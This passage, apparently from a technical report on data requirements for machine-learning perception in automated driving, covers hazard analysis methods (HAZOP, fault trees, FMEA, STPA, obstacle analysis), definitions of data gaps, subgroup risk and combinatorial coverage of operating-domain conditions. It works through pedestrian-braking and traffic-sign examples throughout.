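The distance in the second row comes from a braking calculation. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It needs about 26 metres to stop. If the model recognises people only within 20 metres, the car will still be travelling at about 28 km/h when it reaches them.

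HAZOP is good at exploring variations of parameters already on the list but weaker at finding new ones. For example, nobody will apply the guideword "no" to wheelchairs unless the parameters include mobility aids. HAZOP is also slow. Twenty requirements with eight parameters each and six guidewords give 960 combinations, which would take 80 hours at five minutes each. The results don't show how likely each problem is.

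### Fault trees and failure modes

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as the car hitting a pedestrian at night, and works back to its causes. Engineers join causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them have to happen together. In a car with both a camera and a radar, the collision might happen only if both miss the pedestrian. Under the camera branch, an OR gate could join a dirty lens, a parked van that hides the pedestrian and a shortage of children in the training data. Engineers can write a data requirement to address the shortage, then follow the tree upward to see which hazard the requirement addresses.

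Engineers can also add probabilities to a fault tree. Suppose the camera model misses 2% of pedestrians at night and the radar model misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both models miss the same person 0.2% of the time. But if developers trained both models on the same drives, and those drives included hardly any children, the misses are no longer independent and the combined figure could be as high as 2%. A fault tree can show that one gap in the data undermines both safeguards, as long as someone notices that the gap belongs under both branches.

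The method needs a known hazard to start from, so it does not find new ones. The tree also becomes hard to manage when the system must work in many scenarios.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts of the dataset. A variant, process FMEA, begins with the steps that produce the dataset, such as collection and labelling. Engineers ask how each part or step could fail and how the failure would affect the car. To decide what to fix first, they often score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores.

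For example, the labelling instructions might define a pedestrian as "a person on foot", so annotators leave out wheelchair users. With scores of 9, 5 and 8, this failure gets 360 points. A file-transfer fault that loses a few random images might score 3, 4 and 2, which gives 24. The team would correct the instructions before fixing the transfer fault, and would add a requirement that the pedestrian class include wheelchair users.

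FMEA is detailed, but it considers failures one at a time, so it can miss combinations. Suppose one filter deletes very dark frames as faulty, and another discards any drive with fewer than 1,000 frames left. In a collection of mostly daytime images, each filter might seem to remove very little, but together they could remove every night drive.

### STPA and unsafe braking commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines how a system is controlled. Engineers identify the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of the system's controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give the command when it is needed, give it when it causes a hazard, give it too early or too late, or end it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the engineers look for situations in which each of these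 cases could happen.

The emergency brake could fail to act for a pedestrian, act when nobody is there and a lorry is close behind, act too late, or release too soon. The last failure could happen if a pedestrian passes behind a lamp post for half a second while the car is braking, so that the model stops detecting her and the controller releases the brake. A list of weather and lighting conditions would not include this case. The data would need video sequences in which people disappear and reappear, because single images can't show this.

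The analysis can also cover the people who develop the system. If managers approve the brake for another country without telling the team that collects data, the training set may lack some of that country's road layouts. Abbaspour and colleagues include model training among the interactions that STPA can examine. Acar Celik and colleagues have applied STPA to a machine-learning perception component for cars, in a paper listed by the literature review *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (2024). STPA requires experienced analysts and generates so many scenarios that it can be hard to decide which ones matter.

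Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using all four methods, with HAZOP and STPA for finding problems early and fault trees and FMEA for more detailed checks. They don't compare how many gaps each method finds or how much work each takes. Their case study starts from two finished requirements, so it doesn't show any of the four methods producing a requirement. Their recommendation is based on experience with the methods in other kinds of safety work.

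### Goals, assumptions and obstacles

KAOS, a requirements engineering method, focuses on the assumptions behind a goal. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an automatic brake. The paper divides the top goal, that pedestrians can cross safely, into smaller goals until a single component can be responsible for each one. The perception model has to detect the pedestrian, and the brake controller has to brake after a detection. The plan also depends on the pedestrian being visible, an assumption about the world known as a domain property.

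Requirements engineers write this relationship as *D, S ⊨ R*. If the domain assumptions *D* hold and the system behaves according to its specification *S*, the system meets requirement *R*. An obstacle *O* is a condition that can arise under *D* and *S* and prevents the system from meeting *R*, written *O ⇒ ¬R*. For a machine-learning system, Bennaceur and colleagues count the training data as part of *S*. Adding data is therefore one way to change *S* so that *O* no longer prevents the system from meeting *R*.

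They give adverse weather and small size as two obstacles to detecting a pedestrian. Adverse weather undermines the assumption that the pedestrian is visible. A small pedestrian, such as a child, can be in plain view and still take up too few pixels for the model to recognise.

Before setting a data requirement for fog, engineers have to decide how much fog belongs in the operating domain. They can exclude extreme fog, but they need data for any fog in which the brake is supposed to work. Children clearly belong in the domain, so the data must include people of their size.

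Specifying distance alone isn't enough, because how large a pedestrian appears also depends on height. A 1.1-metre child at 30 metres looks as small as a 1.75-metre adult at 48 metres. The 150 distant pedestrians in the HAZOP table could all be adults. Obstacle analysis would add a requirement, for example, that at least 75 of them be children under 1.2 metres tall.

Bennaceur and colleagues find obstacles by running a trained detector in a driving simulator. Engineers can also look for them before they have a model, by supposing that an assumption is false and asking what could make it so. For example, the assumption that a pedestrian is visible could be false because of glare, a dirty lens, a dark coat against a dark wall or a parked van. The first three could each lead to a requirement for images of that condition. No image will help a camera see someone completely behind a van, so the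 car may have to slow down near parked vehicles instead.

This makes obstacle analysis useful for separating gaps in the data from limits of the system, but its results depend on which assumptions people write down. No outside engineers took part in Bennaceur and colleagues' trial, so it is still unknown whether different teams would find the same obstacles.

### Recording the evidence in layers

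In 2023, Dey and Lee proposed a framework that connects such goals and risks with evidence about a dataset. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) describe the framework's layers in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*. The problem layer contains the system's goals, risks and operating context. The data layer contains the resulting requirements for data collection, representativeness, preparation and annotation. The evidence layer contains the findings that show whether the data meet those requirements.

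Dey and Lee's template has seven fields. For the requirement about children, engineers might fill it in like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Representativeness |
| Identifier | DR-12 |
| Description | The training data include distant children in every combination of lighting and weather |
| Evidence | Counts of children under 1.2 metres tall who are 25 to 50 metres away |
| Acceptance criteria | At least 75 in each of the six combinations |
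| Horizontal trace | DR-07, which tells annotators to record whether a pedestrian is a child |
| Vertical trace | Goal of detecting every pedestrian in the car's path; obstacle of small size |

The evidence comes from exploring the data early, before training. The horizontal trace leads to the metadata on which the count depends.

Some criteria, such as whether the children in the images are varied enough, need judgement as well as counting. Dey and Lee ask several experts and combine their opinions using Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical way of handling incomplete evidence. Each expert divides a total of 1 among "met", "not met" and "don't know". For example, one expert might give 0.6 to "met", 0.1 to "not met" and 0.3 to "don't know", while another gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

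The calculation multiplies every part of one opinion by every part of the other. If one expert says "met" and the other says "met" or "don't know", the product counts towards "met". The total for "met" is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. The same method gives 0.14 for "not met" and 0.06 for "don't know". The remaining 0.23 is conflict, which comes from the products in which one expert says "met" and the other says "not met".

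Dempster's original rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so "met" rises to 0.74. Yager's rule, which Dey and Lee have also used, adds the conflict to "don't know", giving 0.57 for "met", 0.14 for "not met" and 0.29 for "don't know". The advantage of Yager's rule for safety work is that disagreement between experts lowers the reported confidence.

Dey and Lee tried the framework in a preliminary case study on CityPersons, a public dataset for pedestrian detection. They concluded that it helped with understanding data requirements and assessing confidence in the dataset. However, confidence doesn't establish safety, because experts who all overlook wheelchair users may still agree that the dataset is adequate. A doctoral thesis at Ajou University in South Korea, *EviDent-ML* (2025), develops the approach further.

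Peng and colleagues build on the framework to address labelling, which they think general data requirements neglect. Their template separates standard cases from edge cases and exceptions, such as scenes outside the operating domain. A pedestrian's reflection is one edge case. Unless the instructions specify whether to draw a box around it, annotators may label reflections inconsistently and give the model contradictory examples.

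### Conditions that nobody imagined

All these methods depend on someone thinking of the right conditions. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), four engineers at Bosch argue that no list of conditions can be complete. An operating domain describes weather, roads and traffic in general terms, but a camera records pixels, and the possible combinations of light, colour and texture are practically infinite. The engineers conclude that a gap will always remain between the data and the operating domain.

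The list also becomes outdated as the world changes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets. A model trained without them would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. At 20 km/h, a rider covers about 11 metres in two seconds, compared with about 3 metres for someone walking, so software that uses walking speed to predict the rider's position could brake too late.

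A list of required conditions doesn't have to name every detail. Abrecht and colleagues suggest using the operating domain to plan where and when to record, so that recordings from real roads include details nobody specified. Fifty rainy night drives will probably include umbrellas, puddles and reflective jackets even if no requirement mentions them. A test track or simulator contains only what its builders put there. Recording on real roads works best for common details, and rare ones may still be missing.

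Accident records can help engineers find rare and dangerous conditions. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, a simulated dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. They also recommend error guessing, in which engineers use their knowledge of past failures to look for new ones, such as a model that mistakes shadows for obstacles. But accident records mostly describe human drivers' mistakes, so they are unlikely to include a photograph of a person on the back of a van, which a driver would ignore but a model might mistake for a pedestrian.

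Engineers can also use knowledge from outside the team. Barzamini and Shahzad, in *A multi-level semantic web*, built a network of pedestrian-related concepts. They used it to find that one dataset lacked wheelchairs, and a detector became more accurate after they added wheelchairs to the data. A HAZOP group could take its parameters from such a network instead of relying on memory.

Field reports can reveal conditions that are missing from all these sources. According to Abrecht and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use. A large fleet can encounter rare conditions that a test programme misses. If an unlisted condition occurs at random once every 100,000 kilometres on average, a 50,000-kilometre test programme has about a 61% chance of missing it. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each travelling 10,000 kilometres a year, would encounter it about 1,000 times a year.

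Even when a car encounters the condition, the manufacturer learns of a missed pedestrian only if the car records the miss, for example because the radar and camera outputs differed or the driver braked first. Until then, other road users bear the risk. Field monitoring can therefore improve the list, but it doesn't justify leaving out conditions that engineers could have found beforehand.

Engineers have to update the analysis as they learn more. Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim that their method finds every failure. They describe possible scenarios with a grammar, a set of rules for combining people, surroundings and behaviour, and extend it as they make new findings. Their experiments varied features such as pedestrian size, clothing and weather, but the software also supports pets and people who run. Similarly, if field reports reveal trouble with electric scooters, engineers can add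 scooters to the HAZOP parameters and go through the guidewords again. They might then find that the new images contain no scooters at night, few children riding them, or riders whom annotators labelled as pedestrians.

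## What counts as a data gap

A data gap is a condition or quality that a data requirement specifies but the available data lacks or has too little of. Finding one takes both a written requirement and a dataset. For example, the emergency brake's dataset was 1,400 images short of the required minimum for rainy nights. The same dataset would have no such gap for a brake that works only by day, because no requirement would specify night images.

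Some researchers use "gap" more loosely, for a difference between two datasets. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares scenes from the CARLA simulator with scenes from Argoverse, a collection of real drives. One pattern, a vehicle cutting out at an intersection among four road users, appears in 8.2% of the Argoverse scenes and 0.3% of the CARLA scenes, which the paper reports as a coverage gap of 7.9 percentage points. The comparison can suggest where to look, but it can't show that either dataset has too few of these scenes. If a project needs 500 of them, a dataset with Argoverse's mix would have enough at 10,000 scenes (820) but not at 5,000 (410).

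Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, come closer to the strict meaning. They define an operating domain for city trucks and compare it with the domain that existing datasets recorded. Roundabouts matter in this domain because a truck has little room to turn in them. In OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers, they found four roundabouts along the routes of nuScenes and ten along those of TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from a truck. The area within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt, where they plan to record, has 33 that trucks can use. But the researchers set no minimum, so a reader can't tell whether ten is too few. If they required at least 20 different roundabouts, nuScenes would be 16 short and TruckScenes would be 10 short.

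A comparison can also be inconclusive. Kroth and colleagues point out that datasets rarely label temporary changes to the road, such as construction sites, and that no map can supply this information afterwards. A dataset might therefore contain many construction sites that nobody can count. Until someone labels them, engineers should record the result as unknown, not as a pass.

### Problems that resemble a data gap

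Class imbalance means that some classes have many more examples than others. If the minimum is 1,500 examples per class, a set with 9,000 speed-limit signs and 1,600 stop signs is unbalanced but has no gap. A set with 100 of each is balanced but is 1,400 examples short in both classes.

Correcting an imbalance doesn't necessarily add information either. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a widely used set of sign images in 43 classes. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) brought every class in the GTSRB training set to 400 samples, using software to enlarge the small classes artificially and discarding images from the large ones. The benchmark's training images come in runs of 30 that show the same physical sign. A class with 210 images would therefore show only seven physical signs, even after being enlarged to 400.

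A shift between training and deployment is a difference between the mix of conditions in the training data and the mix on the road. It can be deliberate and harmless. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) calculate which training mix gives the lowest overall error for a given deployment mix. Under their model, if two groups are equally hard to learn and error falls with the square root of the number of examples, a group that makes up 1% of real cases should make up about 4.5% of the training data. A collection can also match the road exactly and still have a gap, like the earlier one that had 500 low-sun images when the requirement was 1,500.

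*A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) counts only epistemic uncertainty as a sign of what it calls a dataset coverage gap. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and it leaves some errors that would remain however many examples developers added. In thick fog, for example, distant speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 may produce the same few grey pixels.

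*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) separates the two kinds of error by subtracting the lowest error that any model could achieve from the model's error on the same images. Suppose a model misreads 30% of foggy signs and a perfect model would still misread 25%. Better data or a better model could then remove at most five percentage points. In practice, nobody knows the lowest achievable error. Metzen and colleagues therefore choose subgroups in which the right answer is always clear and treat the unavoidable error as zero. Engineers can't make that assumption for thick fog.

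Wrong labels are also a form of noise, but people can correct them. If a requirement limits the share of wrong labels and the dataset exceeds that limit, the dataset has a gap in quality. Relabelling closes this gap, whereas adding images with the same rate of wrong labels would not.

A performance gap is a condition in which a trained model falls short of its requirement, whatever the cause. Even when the data meet every requirement, the network may be too small or the developers may have stopped training too early. A data gap can also exist without a performance gap. A model trained without examples of wheelchair users might still detect one from the head and shoulders, but the missing examples are still a data gap because nobody could rely on that detection before testing it.

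Moustafa and colleagues use the terms differently in one part of their paper. They accept a model's performance in a subgroup only if the probability that it meets the target is high enough. If it isn't, they distinguish "data gaps", where there are too few data to estimate the performance reliably, from "confirmed performance gaps", where the model is clearly deficient. For example, suppose the model must have at least a 95% probability of reaching 90% recall, and every recall from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before the test. A model that finds all ten pedestrians in a test has only a 69% probability of reaching the target, so the result is a data gap. It would have to find 28 out of 28 to pass. A model that finds 60 out of 100 has a confirmed performance gap. A gap report should specify whether a data gap is in the test set or the training set, because the first requires more test images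 and the second more training images.

### Subgroups, classes and images

The same paper's formal, more precise account of gaps in the training data begins with a list of variables that describe the operating domain. For pedestrian detection, the examples are the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), the weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy) and the distance to the pedestrian. One value for each variable defines a subgroup, written *o*. Time and distance vary continuously, so engineers have to divide them into bands before they can count anything. Two bands for time, three kinds of weather and four bands for distance would give 24 subgroups.

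Each example also has a class *y*, such as "pedestrian", and an image *x*. The probability of drawing a particular example is a product of three factors:

*p(x,y,o) = p(o) · p(y|o) · p(x|y,o)*

The vertical bar means "given", so *p(y|o)* is the share of class *y* within subgroup *o*. A gap can arise in any of the factors, as the invented set of 11,000 brake images shows:

- **Subgroup frequency, *p(o)*.** Only 100 images show rainy nights, which is 0.9% of the set. If rainy nights make up 5% of the driving that the brake is meant for, the set under-represents them.
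- **Class frequency within a subgroup, *p(y|o)*.** Suppose 10 of those 100 images contain a pedestrian, although 30 in every 100 such scenes on the road would. Collecting more rainy nights on empty roads would raise *p(o)* and leave this problem in place.
- **Visual variety, *p(x|y,o)*.** Suppose all ten images show the same woman with the same red umbrella. A count of pedestrians on rainy nights would be ten, but the model would have only one person to learn from.

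Good metadata let engineers count subgroups and classes directly. Visual variety is harder to measure because nobody can list every image that a rainy night might produce. Moustafa and colleagues give no way to calculate this variety, but engineers can use stand-ins such as the number of different people, places and drives.

Which factor a data gap belongs to depends on which variables engineers list. If they list "carries an umbrella", a shortage of umbrellas on rainy nights is a gap in subgroup frequency, which anyone can count. Otherwise, the shortage is part of *p(x|y,o)*, which also includes variation in everything else they didn't list.

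The formulas also describe a classifier, which gives each image one class, but a pedestrian detector may have to find four people and a cyclist in the same frame. For a detector, it makes more sense to count labelled people than images, and to record properties such as distance and occlusion separately for each person.

Moustafa and colleagues start from a trained model and look for gaps by comparing each subgroup's share of the training data with its share in the target operating domain. But matching shares don't rule out a gap, as the low-sun images show. Comparing shares tests for data gaps only when a requirement converts the shares into minimum numbers or states that the training set must match the operating domain.

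### What the average error hides

The risk of a subgroup, written *R(o)*, is the model's average loss on examples from that subgroup. A loss is a number for how wrong an output is. If every error counts as 1 and every correct output as 0, the risk is simply the error rate. The overall risk is the sum of the subgroup risks, each multiplied by how often the subgroup occurs:

*R = Σ p(o) · R(o)*

Here *p(o)* has to be the share on the road, not the share in the training data. Collecting more low-sun images may lower the error in low sun, but it doesn't change how often low sun occurs on the road.

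Suppose low sun makes up 1% of cases and the model is wrong in 40% of them, while it is wrong in 2% of all other cases. The overall error is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.38%. Someone who saw only this figure would have no reason to suspect that the model fails so often in low sun. A random test set of 1,000 cases wouldn't help much, because chance alone typically moves its overall error by about half a percentage point, more than the 0.38 points that the low-sun problem adds.

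A team that chose between models by overall error could also pick the wrong fix. Bringing the low-sun error down to 2% would reduce the overall error to 2.00%, but leaving low sun alone and cutting the error elsewhere from 2% to 1.6% would reduce it to 1.98%. The team would therefore choose the model that still fails in low sun.

### Whether rarity itself raises the risk

Moustafa and colleagues claim that a low *p(o)* typically leads to a higher *R(o)*, and that even small errors in rare subgroups can significantly raise the overall risk. The second claim conflicts with the sum they give just before it. A subgroup with 1% of cases adds only one percentage point to the overall error if the model gets every case wrong, and 0.05 points if it gets 5% of them wrong.

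For the claim about *R(o)*, they offer this equation, in which *E* is the average over the subgroup's images and labels and *L* is the loss:

*R(o) ≈ (1/p(o)) · E[L · p(x,y|o)]*

*R(o)* is an average within the subgroup, so it doesn't depend on how rare the subgroup is. Dividing it by *p(o)* makes the risk appear to grow as the subgroup becomes rarer. A correct formula can contain 1/*p(o)* only if it starts from the joint probability *p(x,y,o)*, which has *p(o)* as a factor, so the two cancel. For example, if 1,000 low-sun encounters produce 50 errors, the error rate is 5%. If low sun becomes half as common and nothing else changes, 500 encounters produce 25 errors, and the rate is still 5%.

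An example shows that the printed equation can't hold in general. Suppose a subgroup has four equally likely images, and the loss is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the loss is 0.2 for every image, the risk is 0.2. Each image has a probability of 0.25 within the subgroup, so if the subgroup makes up 1% of all cases, the equation gives a risk of 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 5, even though the loss can't exceed 1.

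Nor does the claim hold as a rule of thumb without further assumptions, because some rare things are easy to recognise and some common things are hard. The figures in this table are invented:

| Pedestrians | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Added to the overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In reflective jackets on an empty road | 1% | 1% | 0.01 points |
| Partly hidden by parked cars | 30% | 10% | 3.00 points |
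| All others | 69% | 2% | 1.38 points |

The rarest subgroup has the lowest miss rate. A very common subgroup accounts for more than two-thirds of the overall miss rate of 4.39%.

There is better support for the narrower claim that too few training examples of a subgroup can raise a model's error on that subgroup. Rolf and colleagues model this error as *a/nᵏ + b/Nᵐ + c*, where *n* is the number of training examples from the subgroup, *N* is the size of the whole training set, and *c* is a floor that more data of the same kind will not lower. The other letters are constants that are estimated from experiments and differ between subgroups.

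In one experiment, a model sorted photographs of animals and vehicles by whether the subject travels by air or on land. For the animals, *k* was 0.47, so ten times as many animal photographs would cut the part of the error that depends on their number by about two-thirds. For patients under 55 in a set of skin images, *k* was 0.13, so ten times as many examples would cut the corresponding part by only about a quarter. The researchers warn against overinterpreting the exact constants, because quite different values can fit the same results.

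Adding training data from a subgroup doesn't always measurably improve a model's accuracy on that subgroup. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that already had some training and trained them further on datasets of a fixed size, varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. On chest X-rays, the model did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any. On skin images, it was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when the further training left that source out. How differently the model already represented the two subgroups internally was a better predictor of which subgroups would benefit than a subgroup's rarity in the earlier training, poor initial accuracy or an imbalance between its classes, none of which predicted it.

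These results may not apply directly to cars. The models classified X-rays, skin images and online comments, and their earlier training had used a random sample of the same data. A subgroup that made up 0% of the further training data was therefore not new to the model, whereas electric scooters would be new to a detector trained before they appeared. Even so, the experiments weaken the assumption that every rare subgroup needs more data and that adding it will improve the model's performance on that subgroup. An engineer can reasonably start looking for gaps among rare conditions, but has to justify each minimum data requirement separately.

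### The BSI dataset check

The stop-sign example in the BSI report applies the definition to a real collection. Hawkins used about 52,000 camera images from German roads, with 43 classes of traffic sign, to develop a detector for the UK. He doesn't name the collection. The numbers match GTSRB, which has 51,840 images and 43 classes. But GTSRB consists of small patches cut out of traffic scenes, according to *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021), and a detector has to find signs in whole frames.

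He then checked the images against his five data requirements and dealt with each shortfall. A remedy closes a gap if the data then meet the original requirement. It defines the gap away if it removes the shortfall by changing the requirement, the classes or the way of counting, without adding data. Developers can legitimately exclude heavy rain from the operating domain, for example, provided that the car then cannot drive itself in heavy rain.

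Under the completeness requirement, the data had to include samples of each viable combination of the six robustness features. This revealed a shortage of heavy rain, and Hawkins added synthetic images, which closed the gap only in the number of samples. He used simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, and had people inspect a random selection of the AI's images.

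The added images raise the frequency of heavy rain, *p(o)*, but add less visual variety. Three hundred rainy pictures made from 300 dry ones contain no new signs or streets. Generated rain may also lack some of the effects real rain has on camera images, such as drops on the lens or glare from a wet road. The best check would be a set of real heavy-rain images kept aside for testing. Hawkins also used altered images in the final verification where real images of difficult conditions were not available. If the rain in both the training and the verification data is artificial, a good score doesn't show that the detector works in real rain.

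The requirement also sets no minimum number. It is about combinations of features, but Hawkins's table of the data has one column for each level of rain, fog and glare, so it counts each feature separately. A dataset could have 1,000 images in heavy rain and 1,000 in the dark but none with both. N-wise coverage counts combinations.

**Rare wildlife signs.** Another requirement was an equal number of samples for each sign in the UK regulations. Several warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife had too few images, so Hawkins merged them into one class. Merging makes the dataset look balanced without adding any images. For example, if three such signs had 40, 60 and 100 images and the target was 200 per class, the merged class would have exactly 200, but each sign would still have fewer than 200, and the original requirement applied to each sign.

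The merger may do no harm if the car should respond to every wildlife sign in the same way, because it then doesn't need to distinguish the animals. In that case, the developers should rewrite the requirement to cover "any wildlife warning sign" and record why the difference doesn't matter for safety. They should also check that the model recognises the rarest of the three signs, because the merged score could hide a failure on it.

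A more drastic merger of classes can remove distinctions that a car needs. *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning* (2020) used 900 German images in which many of the 43 sign classes appeared fewer than 20 times. It replaced the 43 classes with four: prohibitory, mandatory, danger and stop. Every class then had at least 20 training examples, although stop signs had only 32. But speed limits are prohibitory signs, so a model with these four classes can't tell a limit of 30 from one of 80. A car would need a second model to read the number, and that model would have the same shortage of training examples.

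Hawkins also removed surplus speed-limit images to restore balance, but removing images can create a new gap. If 2,000 speed-limit images include 20 in heavy rain, randomly cutting the set to 400 leaves about four of those. Developers who remove images need to recount the images for every condition afterwards, or choose which images to remove so that they keep the rare ones.

The images had to show only signs that exist on UK roads. Some showed German-only signs, and Hawkins removed them, which fully satisfies that requirement. But the balance requirement covers every sign in the UK regulations, and removing German signs doesn't add the British ones that a German collection lacks. That gap remains, and Hawkins doesn't report how many UK signs are missing.

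That count would probably be large. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a collection of computer-generated signs, contains 211 classes, so 43 is a small selection even for German roads. The UK regulations also define far more than 43 signs. The stop sign looks the same in both countries, so the missing signs may have little effect on the stop-sign requirements. They would matter for a car that also has to obey the other signs, and they are needed to meet the balance requirement as written.

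Synthetic images are one way to supply missing signs. *Synset Signset Germany* has 500 images of each sign. A model trained on them classified more than 80% of signs correctly on all three evaluation datasets, while a model trained on all 211 classes scored 99.6% on the synthetic signs. A high score on synthetic signs is therefore weak evidence of performance on photographs, and the developers of a UK detector would still need real British images for testing.

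Signs that the two countries share can also appear in different surroundings. Most signs stand on the right side of the road in Germany, where people drive on the right, and on the left in Britain. Hawkins required the images to be sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera, but the check he reports covers only the camera's performance and resolution. A reviewer who also compared where the signs appear in the frame might find a gap in visual variety.

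The check could find only problems that at least one of the five requirements mentioned. Hawkins set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing but doesn't say how he chose them. If his images came in runs of 30 per physical sign, as GTSRB's do, and he chose at random, about 99.9% of the signs would have images in both the development and the test data. The test score would then be too high, as it is when both sets contain frames from one drive. If the requirements had included one to keep all images of a physical sign in the same set, he would have had to check for this.

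## Measuring how much of the operating domain the data covers

Hawkins checked his stop-sign images for one condition at a time. Counting combinations of conditions takes five steps:

1. List the conditions and the values each one can take.
2. Exclude combinations that can't occur in the operating domain.
3. Tag every image with its value for each condition.
4. Count the images for each remaining combination.
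5. Compare each count with the required minimum.

Coverage is the share of the required combinations that the dataset contains.

### Counting every combination

In the stop-sign example, rain, fog and glare have four values each and the other three conditions have three, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins wants the conditions to appear for every class of sign, and with 43 classes the total is 74,304. His collection has about 52,000 images. Even if every image showed a different combination, about 30% of the combinations would have no image.

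Engineers can exclude combinations they consider impossible, but too many may still remain. Suppose they decide that glare comes only from the sun and so can't occur in the dark. This removes 432 combinations and leaves 1,296, or 55,728 over all the sign classes, which is still more than the number of images. The exclusion may also be wrong. Oncoming headlights cause glare at night, and a dataset without any headlight glare can pass once these combinations are excluded. Engineers should therefore record a reason for each exclusion.

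The simplest measure treats a combination as covered if it has one image. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, use minimum numbers instead. In simplified notation, their measure is:

*coverage = Σ min(nᵢ, mᵢ) / Σ mᵢ*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of images available for combination *i*, and *mᵢ* is the minimum. Surplus images of one combination can't make up for a shortage of another, because each count is capped at its minimum.

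The two measures give different results for the emergency brake's 11,000 images. All six combinations of lighting and weather appear, so the simple measure gives 100%. If each combination needs at least 1,500 images and any beyond that are ignored, the counts are 1,500, 1,500, 900, 300, 700 and 100. They total 5,000 of the 9,000 images required, so coverage is 56%.

Cheng and colleagues have experts give each value a weight, and the software multiplies the weights to set the minimum number of images for each combination. If night has a weight of 3 and rain a weight of 2, the dataset needs at least six images of rainy nights. This is quicker than asking experts for a separate minimum for every combination, but it makes it hard to single out one dangerous combination, because raising the weight of night to get more rainy nights also raises the minimum for dry nights.

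### Counting pairs and triples

N-wise coverage avoids the huge totals by considering only *n* conditions at a time. With *n* = 2, the dataset must contain every pair of values, such as heavy rain with darkness, whatever the other four conditions are. Software testers call this t-way coverage, which *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) defines as the fraction of possible *n*-value combinations that a test suite covers.

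Three of the stop-sign conditions have four values each, and the other three have three values each. Two four-value conditions form 16 pairs of values, and there are three ways to choose two such conditions. A four-value condition and a three-value one form 12 pairs, and there are nine ways to choose them. Two three-value conditions form nine pairs, and there are three ways to choose them. The total is (3 × 16) + (9 × 12) + (3 × 9) = 183 pairs. The same method gives 847 triples.

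A single image shows 15 pairs at once, because there are 15 ways to choose two of its six values. A small set of well-chosen images can therefore cover all 183. It needs at least 16, since rain and fog alone form 16 pairs and each image can show only one of them. This table gives the same lower limit for each kind of count:

| What engineers count | Six conditions | Images needed, at least | With 43 sign classes | Images needed, at least |
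|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 21 | 4 | 64 | 43 |
| Pairs | 183 | 16 | 1,086 | 172 |
| Triples | 847 | 64 | 8,716 | 688 |
| Full combinations | 1,728 | 1,728 | 74,304 | 74,304 |

The savings grow with the number of conditions. Cheng and colleagues give an example with 20 conditions and about 3.5 billion full combinations, which implies three values per condition. Covering only pairs reduces this to 1,710 combinations. They report 10,260 triples, but their formula gives 30,780.

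The trial used six conditions for a camera that detects cars ahead, including the weather, the number of lanes and whether the lane curves. One rule excluded driving in the second lane of a single-lane road, which left 69 pairs of condition values to cover. The trial started with five images. The software repeatedly chose the combination of conditions that would add the most missing pairs, and the CARLA simulator rendered the scene. Six new images covered all the remaining pairs. The trial measured the rise in coverage but did not test whether the new images exposed errors in a detector.

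In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020) tried the idea on a larger problem at Bosch. Their scenario was a child running across a junction in front of a car, described by ten conditions with 11,520 combinations. They excluded wet or icy roads without reflections, which left 9,216 combinations and 321 pairs. PICT, a free tool for planning software tests, covered all the pairs with 21 tests and all the triples with 73. The researchers already had eight scenarios that covered 175 pairs, and PICT needed 15 more tests to cover the rest.

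They also tried choosing tests at random instead of following a plan. Over 100 runs, 21 tests missed about 28 pairs on average, and 50 tests missed about three. Even 100 tests sometimes missed one or two. Unplanned driving would probably miss more pairs, because snow is much rarer on most roads than in random draws from a list.

A dataset can grow in the same way when engineers discover a new condition. In another experiment, Gladisch and colleagues covered a model of roads and lanes with 420 tests, then added road friction as a condition. All the earlier tests had assumed normal friction. They kept those tests and needed 63 more to cover the three new friction values.

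For real drives, Abbaspour and colleagues describe the corresponding problem of choosing where to drive next so as to close as many of the remaining gaps as possible in the fewest kilometres. A trip on a rainy night might fill several gaps at once, but planners can't control the weather.

### Failures that pairs can miss

The case for covering pairs of factors comes from ordinary software. Gladisch and colleagues cite studies of spacecraft and medical devices in which many errors depended on one factor or a combination of two. A neural network may not fail in the same way. For example, it may recognise a sign despite fog, low light or partial obstruction, or any two of these, but fail when all three occur together.

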